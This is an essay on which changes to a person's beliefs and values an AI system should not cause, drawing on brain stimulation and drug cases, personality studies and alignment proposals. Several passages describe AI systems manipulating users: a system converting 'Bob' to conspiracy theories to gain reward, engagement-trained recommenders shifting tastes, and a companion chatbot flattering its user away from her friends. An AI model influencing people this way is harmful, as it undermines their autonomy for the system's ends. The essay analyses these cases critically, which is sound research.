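# When changing someone's mind is illegitimate: tests from brain stimulation and psychoactive drugs for AI systems

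## What a ban on altering minds must define, and why brain treatments can test it

Artificial intelligence systems that talk with people can change what those people believe, want and value. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make such systems act as people want them to, ask which of these changes a system ought not to cause. Medical ethicists have worked on a similar question for longer, because some treatments for brain disorders alter a patient's moods, tastes or values along with the symptoms. These treatments are neurointerventions, which change mental states by acting physically on the brain through surgery, drugs or electric current. One of them, deep brain stimulation (DBS), delivers current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Philosophers began arguing over DBS after interview studies in the early 2000s in which some patients said they no longer felt like themselves (Pugh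 2020, *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*).

No useful AI system could obey the simplest rule, which would forbid it to change its users' minds at all. A chemistry tutor, for example, has failed if its student believes exactly what she believed before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots offer. Preventing change can also wrong someone. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a conference abstract, says that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and blocking legitimate ones.

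Limiting the ban to bad changes still requires someone to say which changes are bad. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) classes learning as permissible change and induced addiction as manipulation. Few people would dispute either example, but it is harder to state the rule that separates them. Franklin and colleagues look for that rule in people's own preferences about how their preferences form. This is a promising start, but it leaves open which processes people would refuse and what to do when they have no view.

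It is also hard to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence by looking at the means. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much can value learning be disentangled*, observes that anyone who explains a difficult matter simplifies it, leaves things out and stresses some points over others, and that a skilled manipulator does the same. Requiring truth helps only so much, because true information can lead someone to a worse choice. A commenter on the post gives the example of a gambler who believes that slot machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, when the real figures are 1/2 and 2/3. He is too hopeful about both, but he plays B, which is the better machine. If he is then shown a long run of genuine results from B, his estimate for B drops to about 2/3, his estimate for A stays at 1, and he switches to the worse machine. He has been told nothing false, and his beliefs are more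 accurate than before. The post concludes that a rule can exclude extreme manipulation and probably little more. Another commenter replies that the failure of naive definitions does not show that no good one exists. That seems right, so the task is to find a test, meaning a definition of illegitimate change that can be used to decide a particular case.

### How stimulation and drugs act

Brain treatments are useful for trying out tests because electrical stimulation doesn't work by giving the patient reasons. If his tastes shift when a doctor turns up the current, persuasion can't explain the change.

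The US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke describes the procedure in *Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS)*. A surgeon inserts a thin insulated wire into the brain through a small opening in the skull, and a second wire under the skin connects it to a battery pack, usually near the collarbone. The pack sends pulses that change the electrical activity at the target. A doctor then adjusts the pulses, often over several visits, and the patient gets a handheld programmer that can switch the device off. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, date the first US approvals to 1997 for essential tremor, 2002 for Parkinson's disease and 2003 for dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. More than 100,000 people have had an implant for Parkinson's, according to Breindl (2026) in *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows*. Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric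 condition with US approval, which is limited and humanitarian. Using the treatment for depression remains experimental. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients into remission* (2026) describes a trial with six patients and no control group.

Electrical current meant for a movement circuit can spread to the surrounding tissue, which sometimes affects the patient's mind. Sremic and colleagues list apathy, anger and mania among the reported effects. Mania occurs most often when the current reaches one part of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps the body prepare to move. Doctors can usually manage the mania by changing the stimulation settings.

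That adjustability is why people call DBS reversible. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, finds the label too loose and distinguishes two senses. In the weak sense, an effect is reversible if it need not last. In the stronger sense, which Pugh calls "full-blooded", someone can also control when the effect stops and when it returns. A common cold is reversible only in the weak sense. Many effects of DBS, good and bad, depend on the current in the short term and so are reversible in the full-blooded sense, but others are not. Inserting the wires can scar tissue, two patients treated for chronic pain developed epilepsy, and more than four and a half years of stimulation may reorganise the brain enough for the benefit to persist with the current off. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, an animal experiment, also found that the effects remaining a month after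 stimulation ended differed with the region the electrodes had reached.

Psychoactive drugs are less precise. A drug travels in the blood and acts wherever its receptors are, and once swallowed, it keeps working until the body clears it. It can also have mental effects that nobody intended. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* recounts how GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, entered research on alcohol after patients unexpectedly lost interest in drinking. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, reports a US survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started such a drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey cannot show that the drug was the cause. Trials provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. An early trial of exenatide missed its main drinking target,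 while in later trials semaglutide reduced craving and heavy-drinking days but did not improve every measure.

Stopping a drug is also harder than pressing a button. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* warns that up to half of patients who stop long-term antidepressants may have symptoms such as insomnia, nausea and agitation, usually for a few weeks and occasionally for months. Drugs that leave the body quickly tend to cause more withdrawal symptoms. Psychiatrists dispute how common these symptoms are. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* compares a 2019 estimate of 56% with a later one of 31%. In *Double counting, double standards*, Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) defend the lower figure and object that their critics excluded data from 97% of the patients.

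A few drugs may cause changes that last after the drug has left the body. Timmermann and colleagues, in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after they took psychedelics and found a shift away from the view that everything is physical, which mostly lasted at least six months. The commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* cites a more recent study that followed people over time and found little or no such change. If the effect is real, it resembles a conversation more closely than DBS does, because the changed belief remains after the cause has ended.

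### The same individual with a different story

Pugh distinguishes two things patients could mean when they say that DBS made them a different person. One concerns numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time. Because of numerical identity, it is fair to hold a woman to debts she ran up ten years ago, and sensible for her to worry about her own old age. On one family of theories, it consists in being the same living human animal, and DBS leaves that animal alive. Derek Parfit's rival theory ties it to psychological links, such as memories of earlier events, intentions later carried out, and beliefs and desires that persist. For Parfit, the links from one day to the next are strong enough if they number at least half of those that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. A patient can acquire a gambling habit, lose his ambition and fall out with his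 wife while staying far above that threshold. Advanced Alzheimer's disease might take someone below it. Pugh sees little evidence that DBS typically changes so much of a person's psychology, and a chatbot seems even less likely to do so.

The complaint that a treatment harmed someone by stripping away what she cared about depends on the metaphysical claim that she still exists afterwards.

Narrative identity is who someone is according to the story that makes sense of their traits, values and past. DBS could damage it. The philosopher Marya Schechtman requires that a person be able to explain why her story runs as it does, and that the story fit the facts. A patient with a sudden new passion may have no explanation except the device. The philosopher Françoise Baylis answers that "I agreed to the treatment" is an explanation. She adds that if every disruption of a life story threatens identity,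 then so does the disease, and the charge against DBS becomes trivial. Bereavement, emigration and falling in love also disrupt life stories, so disruption alone cannot show that a treatment or a conversation wronged someone.

Three other terms recur in these arguments. Authenticity is the degree to which a trait, value or choice is the person's own. Autonomy is self-government. On a standard definition in bioethics, a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with substantial understanding, and free of controlling influences such as manipulation. Using that definition to explain what manipulation is would be circular. Decision-making capacity is narrower than autonomy. It is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice, and people can have it while choosing based on values that are hardly their own.

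Pugh also sorts the tests for deciding which changes matter into two kinds. Content tests look at what changed. Witt and colleagues, for instance, worry about changes to core attitudes, the ones on which a person's other attitudes rest, and a test that measured the size of a personality change would also be a content test. Process tests, such as Schechtman's, look at how the change came about. Theories of the true self can be of either kind. Suppose two people lose their taste for wine, one after reading about liver disease and the other after a month on a diabetes drug. Only a process test can distinguish these cases. But if a sound argument leads one person to change toothpaste and another to leave her church, a pure process test treats the two changes alike.

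### What a usable test has to do

Four requirements separate a usable test from a merely plausible one.

1. It sorts the clear clinical cases correctly. Pugh describes an elderly man in whom stimulation brought on aggressive hypersexuality, and who admitted, once the urge had passed, that he did not want it and could not control it. Something went wrong there. DBS can also free a patient from compulsions that ruled her day, and she too has changed, for the better. A test that condemns both changes, or clears both, is useless.
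2. It needs only facts that an AI could have. A chatbot has the text of a conversation and perhaps some record of earlier ones. It has no brain scan and cannot interview the user's husband.
3. The influence under judgment cannot itself make the result favourable.
4. It permits honest argument, teaching and help that the user has requested.

A model built by Carroll and colleagues shows most clearly why the third requirement is needed. If a test relies on the judgment of the person after the change, it favours whoever changed him most thoroughly. The usual mathematics of AI training scores every outcome with one fixed function, but in this model the scoring function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In their example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the exposure at −100 before he is converted and at +100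 afterwards. If the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores as he gives them, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, so after n steps the total is −100 + 100(n − 1). That is positive from the third step on, so the system converts him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the system gains by converting him from the first step.

Using the original Bob's preferences instead avoids this, but if Bob had arrived as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have reason to keep him one, whatever he later came to think. A more cautious rule allows a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and a tutor under such a rule might never be allowed to teach. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either led to undesirable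 influence or was too cautious to be practical.

These toy examples do not prove that a good test is impossible. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers with a different story attached can make the influence seem welcome, so the formula may leave out whatever separates good influence from bad. This suggests looking for a test in real cases, which contain the missing information if anything does.

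### Three conversations

Clinical cases cannot show by themselves whether a test suits an AI. Three imagined conversations, the standing cases, supply the rest.

In the meat case, a user discusses the ethics of eating animals with an assistant. It gives him sound arguments and answers his objections honestly, and he gives up meat. In the companion case, a chatbot sold as a friend flatters its user every day until she values it above her human friends. In the coach case, a user who drinks too much asks a coaching chatbot to help him stop wanting alcohol, rather than to help him resist the desire.

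Most people would presumably allow the first and third cases and object to the companion. But the surface features of the cases don't easily explain that judgment. The man who gave up meat never asked anyone to change him, and the change reaches his moral values. The coach directly targets a desire, as a semaglutide injection might. The companion's user may well be the most contented of the three, and every compliment she received may have been true.

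### Where the analogy gives out

An AI works through words, which can convey reasons, while an electric current cannot. Brain stimulation is therefore easy to condemn under any test that objects to bypassing a person's judgment. Flattery is harder to classify because it uses language but may give the listener no reasons to consider. Judgments about brain stimulation therefore settle less about the process of influence than about its content.

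Patients are also ill and choose their treatment, whereas the companion's user had no disorder and signed up for company. But patients' choices may not be fully free or informed. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates for DBS may be desperate, tend to overestimate the benefits and often remember little of what they consented to. Of the 77 publications it reviewed, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, and only two were original articles with quantitative data. The clinical record is therefore more useful for finding cases to think about than for estimating how often they occur. It is also often unclear whether the stimulation caused a given change, because the disease progresses during treatment and recovery from a long illness is itself upsetting.

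Brain stimulation can also be switched off, so a doctor can see what the patient wants without it. Nobody can remove a conversation from someone's past to make the same comparison.

A clinician is also accountable. A doctor who programs a stimulator knows the patient, sees her again, has to ask for her consent as treatment goes on, and can lose a licence over the treatment. The companion's user deals only with an app, and nobody at the company may have noticed that she stopped calling her friends.

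## Judging by how much of the person changed

Perhaps changing someone's mind is illegitimate when the change is too great. The fear that an electrode could turn a patient into somebody else rests on this idea. It also appeals to people writing rules for AI systems, because engineers can at least try to measure how much has changed. Under this test, a change is illegitimate if it is too large, too fast, or reaches the person's core values. A change can meet some of these conditions and not others. Losing one's faith over thirty years is a large change but a slow one, while switching banks after a single phone call is fast but hardly matters.

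### Core attitudes

The number of changed opinions would be a poor measure of how much a person has changed. A man who revises his view of forty films has changed more opinions than a man who stops caring about his children, but only the second man's friends would be alarmed. *Deep Brain Stimulation and the Search for Identity* (Witt, Kuhn and colleagues, 2011) proposes a core-periphery model to explain the difference. On this model, some of a person's beliefs, desires and plans are more central than others to who she is, and she becomes "another person", in the everyday sense, if and only if her core attitudes change.

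Endorsing an attitude on reflection cannot be what puts it in a person's core, although this is a popular explanation. Witt and colleagues illustrate the explanation with Sheila, a New Yorker who regularly visits her grandmother in a nursing home. One day she doesn't feel like going, thinks it over, and sides with her desire to visit. Later she turns down a good job on the west coast so that she can keep visiting. On the popular account, the visits are central to Sheila because she keeps ranking them above other things. But to rank them she needs some idea of the life she wants, and that idea already consists of desires that matter to her more than others do.

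Witt and colleagues look instead at which attitudes depend on which others. They compare core attitudes to the load-bearing walls of a house. If a firm believer stops believing in God, many other beliefs lose their support, whereas very little follows if he stops believing that it is windy outside. The dependence runs in one direction. Suppose Sheila wants to buy roses for her grandmother and then learns that her grandmother dislikes flowers. She no longer wants to buy them, but her concern for her grandmother is unchanged and is the reason she changes her mind.

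The model fits a case that Witt and colleagues take from an earlier interview study. A 38-year-old journalist with Parkinson's disease said before surgery that fighting the disease gave meaning to her life. Stimulation improved her movement by 75%. Eighteen months after it began, she had lost her taste for her work and her interest in her family, and she had given up her job. If the rest of her life depended on a few commitments, losing them would explain why so much changed at once. The treatment's success may even have removed one of those commitments, since it is hard to build a life around fighting a disease that has largely receded.

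As a test, though, the model lacks a threshold. Core attitudes are supposed to support "many or most" of a person's other attitudes, but "many" can be far fewer than "most". Suppose a woman has a thousand attitudes, of which her vegetarianism supports 60, her career 300 and her religion 600. Only her religion is core if a core attitude must support most of the others, but all three might be if supporting many is enough. It is also unclear how to count attitudes, since the belief that trains run late could be one attitude or one for each train. However, Witt and colleagues set out to explain what people mean by "becoming another person", and they treat whether such a change is wrong as a separate question. They also doubt that the usual personality questionnaires could detect such a change, because these score traits and do not record which attitudes depend on which.

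Witt and colleagues accept that upbringing, and even manipulation, can put attitudes into the core. This is plausible as psychology, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to turn the model into a rule. A rule that protected the core would also protect attitudes a cult had put there, and would count against a friend who argued the cult member out of them.

### Deep changes that nobody condemns

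Baylis's triviality objection, that every dramatic event disrupts a life story, applies at least as strongly to a test based on the size of the change. Having a child can change what a woman fears, how she spends her money and whom she would die for, sometimes within a week. That change is large, fast and central to who she is, but nobody thinks she has been wronged.

Pugh treats the appeal to core attitudes as one possible reply, since it offers a way to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. It helps with smaller upheavals, such as a promotion or a house move, which usually leave a person's deepest commitments unchanged. But parenthood, religious conversion and the death of a spouse do change those commitments, so the test would still condemn some innocent changes, though fewer than before.

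*Becoming more oneself?*, a paper on patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, answers Baylis differently. It argues that DBS "is not just any event", because the brain helps make people who they are. It adds that illness and stigma may well change someone's identity, but DBS can still change it too. The second point is right, but the first abandons the size test. If the electrode is suspect and having a baby is not, even though both change the person equally, then the objection is to how the electrode works.

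The test also misses some changes it should catch. Suppose a search engine secretly orders its results so that a million undecided voters become one percentage point more likely to favour a candidate. Most people would object, even though no individual voter has changed noticeably and no one's core values need have changed.

### How much patients change

Someone could accept all this and still defend the test as a rule of thumb. If treatment seldom changed people much, and the large changes were mostly bad, the size of a change would be a useful warning sign. There is less evidence on whether patients follow this pattern than the amount of philosophical writing suggests.

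In 2018 Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the studies behind the claim that DBS changes personality, identity, autonomy and related features of a person. The most striking finding, according to Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, was that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link. None of the eight primary studies had a control group. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that ethicists may have been relying on speculation. Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes appear to be relatively rare, but they think a change can matter morally whether the stimulation or the patient's recovery caused it.

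It is hard to establish that personality changes are rare when the instruments may miss them. *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments* (Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen, 2016) describes a study of Parkinson's patients in which Lewis and colleagues combined interviews with standard scales, including ones for mood, apathy and impulsivity. In the interviews, 22% of patients and 44% of their caregivers reported a change in the patient's personality. The scales, which are easier to administer than interviews, did not adequately register these changes. The gap between patients and caregivers is a problem for any AI system that would have to judge the size of a change from its user's own messages.

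In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) tried to measure personal change in numbers while keeping what interviews capture. Before surgery, each Parkinson's patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients most often named traits such as humour, optimism and sociability. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, separately rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and six and twelve months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds. The researchers called a change meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores in a group are spread) between the first rating and the six-month rating.

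By that standard, 27 of the 49 patients changed. Only four had lost some of a characteristic they valued, and the other 23 had gained more of at least one. The care partners' ratings were similar, with losses in four patients and gains in 21. Improvement in movement did not predict losses or gains.

A size test that flagged every one of these patients with a meaningful change would have flagged 27 people, and 23 of them (85%) had become more like what they hoped to remain. This is the best evidence against using the size of a change even as a rule of thumb. However, the count covers only the three characteristics that each patient was afraid to lose. It would miss a new gambling habit unless the habit weakened one of those three, although the researchers also used broader personality questionnaires that might have picked it up.

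A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used the Big Five personality traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable mood) and openness. Seventeen patients with DBS and 15 with a pump that delivers a Parkinson's drug into the intestine looked back and reported whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. A close relative of each patient rated the patient in the same way. Twelve of the 17 DBS patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of the 17 relatives reported more neuroticism. These patients and relatives also disagreed about agreeableness. Eight patients thought it had risen, while seven relatives thought it had fallen, according to the results section,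 although the number in the abstract is four.

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from how the researchers defined a change. Scharfenort and colleagues scored each answer as −1, 0 or +1, averaged the answers for each trait, and counted any average below zero as a decrease. A patient who marked seven of the eight extraversion items as unchanged and one as decreased would average −0.125 and be counted as less extraverted. Merner and colleagues would probably have ignored such a small change.

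Memory is another likely source of disagreement. Merner and colleagues collected a rating before surgery, whereas the DBS patients in the later study had to recall what they had been like a median of four years earlier, and their disease had progressed since then. The studies also recruited patients differently. Merner and colleagues approached consecutive patients and enrolled 52 of the 54 who were eligible, while most of the other sample came from a questionnaire posted to 67 patients, of whom 39 replied. People who had noticed a change may have been more likely to reply. Stimulation also can't explain all of the reported change, because 10 of the 15 pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains, reported becoming less conscientious.

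Results in earlier research also varied with the method used. Ineichen and colleagues describe two retrospective studies by one research group. In the earlier one, personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. The later one used a different inventory and found traits unchanged. Such findings are harder to compare because, as Sremic and colleagues remark, scholars have never agreed on a definition of personality. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the field and found small samples, a single randomised trial, and little evidence that broad traits change. The review shares three authors with the 2024 study, so the two are not fully independent. Still, a study that rates people before and after treatment deserves more weight than one that relies on their memories,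 and the claim that DBS usually takes away traits patients value looks doubtful.

Better-controlled studies would not fix the test. Suppose a placebo-controlled trial found that an antidepressant lowered neuroticism and raised extraversion, even after allowing for how far the patients' depression had lifted. That would show that the drug itself had shifted two broad traits. But most of the patients would presumably be glad to be less anxious and more outgoing, so a test that counted the shift against the drug would be treating a benefit as a harm.

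### Limits on preference change

Some AI researchers have nonetheless proposed limits on how far a system may move its users. Recommender systems choose the posts or videos that a person sees, and one trained to keep people engaged over a long period has an incentive to make their tastes easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest penalising the system for doing so. They name some shifts that they are prepared to trust and treat a large departure from those as a reason to investigate, without trying to say which shifts are bad.

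The penalty needs a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the influence being judged. Let x be the item a user picks at some moment, u her tastes at that moment under the recommender, and s the tastes she would have had on the baseline. All three are lists of numbers, and the dot product of an item and a set of tastes is the item's value to someone with those tastes. The distance between her tastes under the recommender and her baseline tastes is the expected value of x·u − x·s, added up over time. Suppose a user arrived for cookery videos and now watches street fights, but would still prefer cookery if the recommender hadn't influenced her. The fights score high on u and low on s, so the distance is large.

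Carroll and colleagues try two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because a system that followed it blindly would try to keep people exactly as they were. The second is how the user's tastes would drift if the feed were random. This stands in for an ideal they cannot implement, in which the user could take in all the available content and steer her own development. A random feed is at least not shaped by the recommender's aims.

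The penalty worked in simulation. Without it, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 by users' initial tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. But the researchers had designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they say they cannot guarantee the same result with real people.

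A baseline is harder to find for a chatbot than for a video feed. Someone could build a feed that shows random videos, but a chatbot that produced random words couldn't hold a conversation. Researchers could instead compare the chatbot with silence, a search engine, a blunt friend or another company's chatbot, but each baseline would give a different estimate of how much the user had changed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, face this problem in a more general proposal. One of their constraints, bounded influence, limits how far and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences, using a cumulative budget, B, and a limit for each step. Suppose the limit per step is 0.05 and the budget is 0.20. A user chooses between two options each week, and over ten weeks the probability of her choosing the first falls from 0.80 to 0.50, by 0.03 a week. Each step is within the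 limit, but the total change of 0.30 exceeds the budget. Without the budget, a system could shift a user's preferences any distance in small enough steps.

That calculation follows Kanwal and Tran's description in words, but their formula works differently. At each step, it measures the whole distance between the person's expected preferences and their baseline value, then adds up these distances. If the baseline stays at 0.80, the distance is 0.03 in the first week and 0.06 in the second, which already breaks the limit of 0.05. By the tenth week, the sum is 0.03 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 1.65, more than eight times the budget.

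The formula's limit per step caps how far a person is from the baseline, not how fast she changes, and its budget counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose one good lesson moves a student by 0.03 and she never changes again. If the baseline stays fixed, she uses another 0.03 of the budget every week, and in the seventh week her total reaches 0.21 and exceeds the budget. Under this formula, a lesson she forgets counts as safer than one she remembers. Kanwal and Tran could fix this by adding up the changes from one step to the next, which seems closer to what they intend.

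Fixing the arithmetic would not solve a deeper problem. Suppose a user's probability of choosing a meat dish over a vegetarian one falls from 0.80 to 0.50 because she has been hearing good arguments. Now suppose her probability of choosing an evening with friends over one with a chatbot falls by the same steps because the chatbot flatters her. If the baseline probability is also the same, the verdicts must be the same, whatever the budget and the limit.

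The choice of baseline could separate the two cases. If the diner's baseline is a conversation with an honest friend who knows the same arguments, the assistant may have added nothing to the change. If the lonely user's baseline is a friend who doesn't flatter, the chatbot accounts for nearly all of the change. Kanwal and Tran allow for such choices and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for teaching. But whoever picks the honest friend for one case and the friend who doesn't flatter for the other has already decided which influence is legitimate, and the distance calculated with the formula reflects that decision.

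Bounded influence is only one of Kanwal and Tran's five constraints. Another forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This would rule out flattering someone with lies, but not obviously with true compliments.

### Verdicts on the three conversations

Different versions of the test give different results in the meat case. If the user gives up meat after one evening's discussion, the change is fast, and at several meals a week it is fairly large. It would fail a speed limit, although a good argument often works quickly or not at all. Under the core-periphery model, the change passes if he already cared about animal suffering but hadn't thought about where his dinner came from. Like Sheila dropping the roses, he has adjusted a peripheral habit to fit a central concern. If the arguments gave him that concern for the first time, they may have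 changed his core, in which case the change fails the test even though the conversation was honest.

The test handles the companion case better. Much of most people's lives depends on friendship, so a user who comes to value a chatbot above her friends has probably changed near the core, and a test based on changes there would count this as illegitimate. A speed limit might miss the change, because flattery can work slowly. If she moved by 0.01 a week for fifteen weeks, she would move by 0.15 in total, which is within both of the example's limits if they apply to weekly steps and their total. But if the core test rules out the companion's influence, it would also rule out that of a new human friend who drew her away from her old ones by being better company.

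In the coach case, the user has asked for a large change, but under this test the size of the change counts against making it. The core-periphery model makes this problem worse. A heavy drinker's desire for alcohol may support many other desires, about which friends to see, which way to walk home and what to set money aside for, so by the load-bearing standard it could well be a core attitude. Kanwal and Tran recognize a version of the problem. They concede that comparing a person with how he would have been without help is not enough when he would have stayed addicted. The more drinking has taken over his life, the more strongly a test of this kind counts against the coach helping him stop wanting alcohol.

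## Judging by the route of the influence

The man who gave up meat and the user who came to prefer her chatbot to her friends seem to differ in how they changed. The size of the change cannot separate them. He weighed some arguments, and it isn't obvious that she weighed anything. This suggests a test on which a change is illegitimate if it bypasses the person's ability to weigh reasons, meaning that it alters their attitudes without engaging that ability. For example, someone who loses his taste for wine on a diabetes drug has not used that ability, as he would have if he had lost it after reading about liver disease.

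### Inside and outside the skull

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz rejects the idea that we can separate legitimate from illegitimate influence by whether it acts on the mind, as an argument seems to, or on the brain, as an electrode seems to. Focquaert and Schermer (2015) debate the matter with him in *Moral Enhancement*. Every change of mind is also a change in the brain, so nobody can target one without changing the other. Nor can "direct" mean that an influence takes fewer steps to have its effect. Bublitz compares watching psychedelic patterns on a screen with swallowing a drug that produces the same visions. The light sets off activity in the brain as soon as it hits the retina, while the drug has to pass through digestion and cross from the blood into the brain. By that measure the screen is more direct, which is the reverse of what people usually mean.

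Bublitz keeps the distinction between direct and indirect interventions but defines it by "the route that stimuli take". Indirect interventions reach a person through the senses, while direct ones, such as electricity, magnetic fields or chemicals, take another route. This matters to him because people have more control over what they see and hear than over a voltage. His chapter *Why Means Matter* adds that direct interventions regularly bypass the recipient's resistance. But he ultimately cares about control, and a patient who sets her own stimulator has plenty of it, even though the effects arrive without any effort from her.

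The philosopher Neil Levy defends the opposite view, the parity principle, which holds that the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant. He writes in *Cognitive Enhancement* that "what matters is how the intervention affects the agent". He is answering Bublitz and the criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel, who argue that direct interventions leave people with states of mind that they control less and that reflect them less well.

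One of Levy's arguments starts from the extended mind thesis, the claim that someone's mental states can extend beyond the skull, for instance into a notebook she relies on to remember things. If so, tampering with the notebook is tampering with her mind. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy concludes that being internal does not by itself make brain interventions especially problematic. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the parity principle that depends on this thesis. But Levy's conclusion doesn't need the thesis, since burning an amnesiac's only notebook would do him serious harm whether or not the notebook was part of his mind.

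Parity and the route test also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a pilot explains turbulence to Anna, who stops being afraid of flying, and someone secretly drugs Ben's coffee, which removes his fear too. Both then learn that the airline has been skipping its inspections. Anna's fear comes back, as it should, and Ben stays calm. The two interventions therefore had different effects, and Levy can object to the drug on that basis alone. On this reading the route is only evidence about the effect, and sometimes it is misleading evidence. Pugh and colleagues describe a possible example. If anorexia involves a loss of control over compulsive wants, brain stimulation might restore that control. The patient would then be better able to act on the reasons she already has, even though the stimulation itself gave her none.

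### Effort and good reasons

Focquaert and Schermer agree that the brain and the mind are not separate targets. They distinguish interventions by "the process by which the changes come about". An active intervention requires the person to take part, as when a patient in cognitive behavioural therapy practises new ways of thinking. Deep brain stimulation is passive, and drugs fall somewhere in between. People can also reflect on passive changes, but Focquaert and Schermer think this is less likely, because the changes may be abrupt or hard to notice.

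The effort a person puts into changing her mind is a poor guide to whether the influence was legitimate. Bublitz imagines a state that screens a film about refugees across the country and changes many viewers' opinions on immigration, though they only had to sit and watch. Someone who takes LSD may spend hours examining her altered perceptions and reconsidering old questions. Judged by effort, the drug would be a more legitimate influence than the film.

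Schermer and Focquaert (2015), in a second reply titled *Moral Enhancement*, answer the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, who proposes asking whether an influence changes someone by giving them good reasons to change. Shaw's test handles several cases that the senses-based definition gets wrong. Hypnosis and subliminal messages depend on the recipient grasping concepts, so they are not direct interventions, but they give the recipient no reasons. Deception can also fail the test. Shaw imagines a weak-willed person who is told that he has taken a pill for self-control and behaves better because he believes it. He has reasoned from what he was told, but it was false. Schermer and Focquaert accept most of this and place hypnosis towards the passive end of their scale, with subliminal suggestion at the very end.

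Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues for a right against some influences that work through processes insensitive to reasons for or against the change. The clearest violations are neurointerventions without consent. He also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, which are prize packages in computer games that condition players through rewards. Douglas's condition and Shaw's classify these examples the same way but can differ on a plausible lie. The listener's reasoning may be working well, and she would have rejected a clumsier lie, yet she has no good reason for her new belief.

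Neither condition works as a rule for clinics on its own. Stimulation made one man hypersexual and freed another patient from her compulsions, and neither change came about through the patient's own reasoning. Shaw therefore allows direct interventions when the recipient consents beforehand and approves afterwards. She also points out that a natural fall in hormone levels can reduce a man's taste for risk without giving him any reasons, and nobody thinks his autonomy has suffered, but people object when somebody else lowers his hormones to manipulate him.

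### Whether the current or the recovery changed the patient

Applying the test to a patient requires knowing what changed him. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease gets an implant, recovers most of his movement and leaves his wife. The stimulation may have altered his feelings directly. Or he may no longer need a carer, and may have thought about his marriage and decided to go. In that case he weighed reasons, and the change should pass the test. The causal question, as Pugh and colleagues call it, is whether stimulation produced the change directly or the change followed from the patient's improvement.

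A trial that switches the current on and off looks ideal for answering the question. Pugh and colleagues work through three results it could produce.

In scenario A, the patient's personality changes only while the current is on, and his symptoms do not improve. Recovery can't explain a change in someone who hasn't recovered, so stimulation is the likely cause. In scenario B, his symptoms improve but his personality stays the same. Recovery evidently doesn't have to change personality, which weakens the recovery explanation. In scenario C, his symptoms improve, and his personality changes only while the current is on.

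Scenario C is often what happens when patients do change, but it doesn't show whether the current made the man restless directly or by letting him walk again. Switching off the current ends both the stimulation and his ability to walk, so he will calm down in either case.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group of people who improved as much as the DBS patients, from the same starting point, without DBS. Few such people exist, because doctors often turn to DBS only after other treatments have failed. Researchers could hardly justify creating this group by assigning patients to surgery that destroys a small area of brain tissue, because for Parkinson's disease that surgery has more adverse effects than DBS and helps less. Newer electrodes that steer the current could partly get around the problem. If a personality change varied independently of symptom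 relief, the likely cause would be current spilling into nearby tissue, but if the two rose and fell together, recovery could still explain the change.

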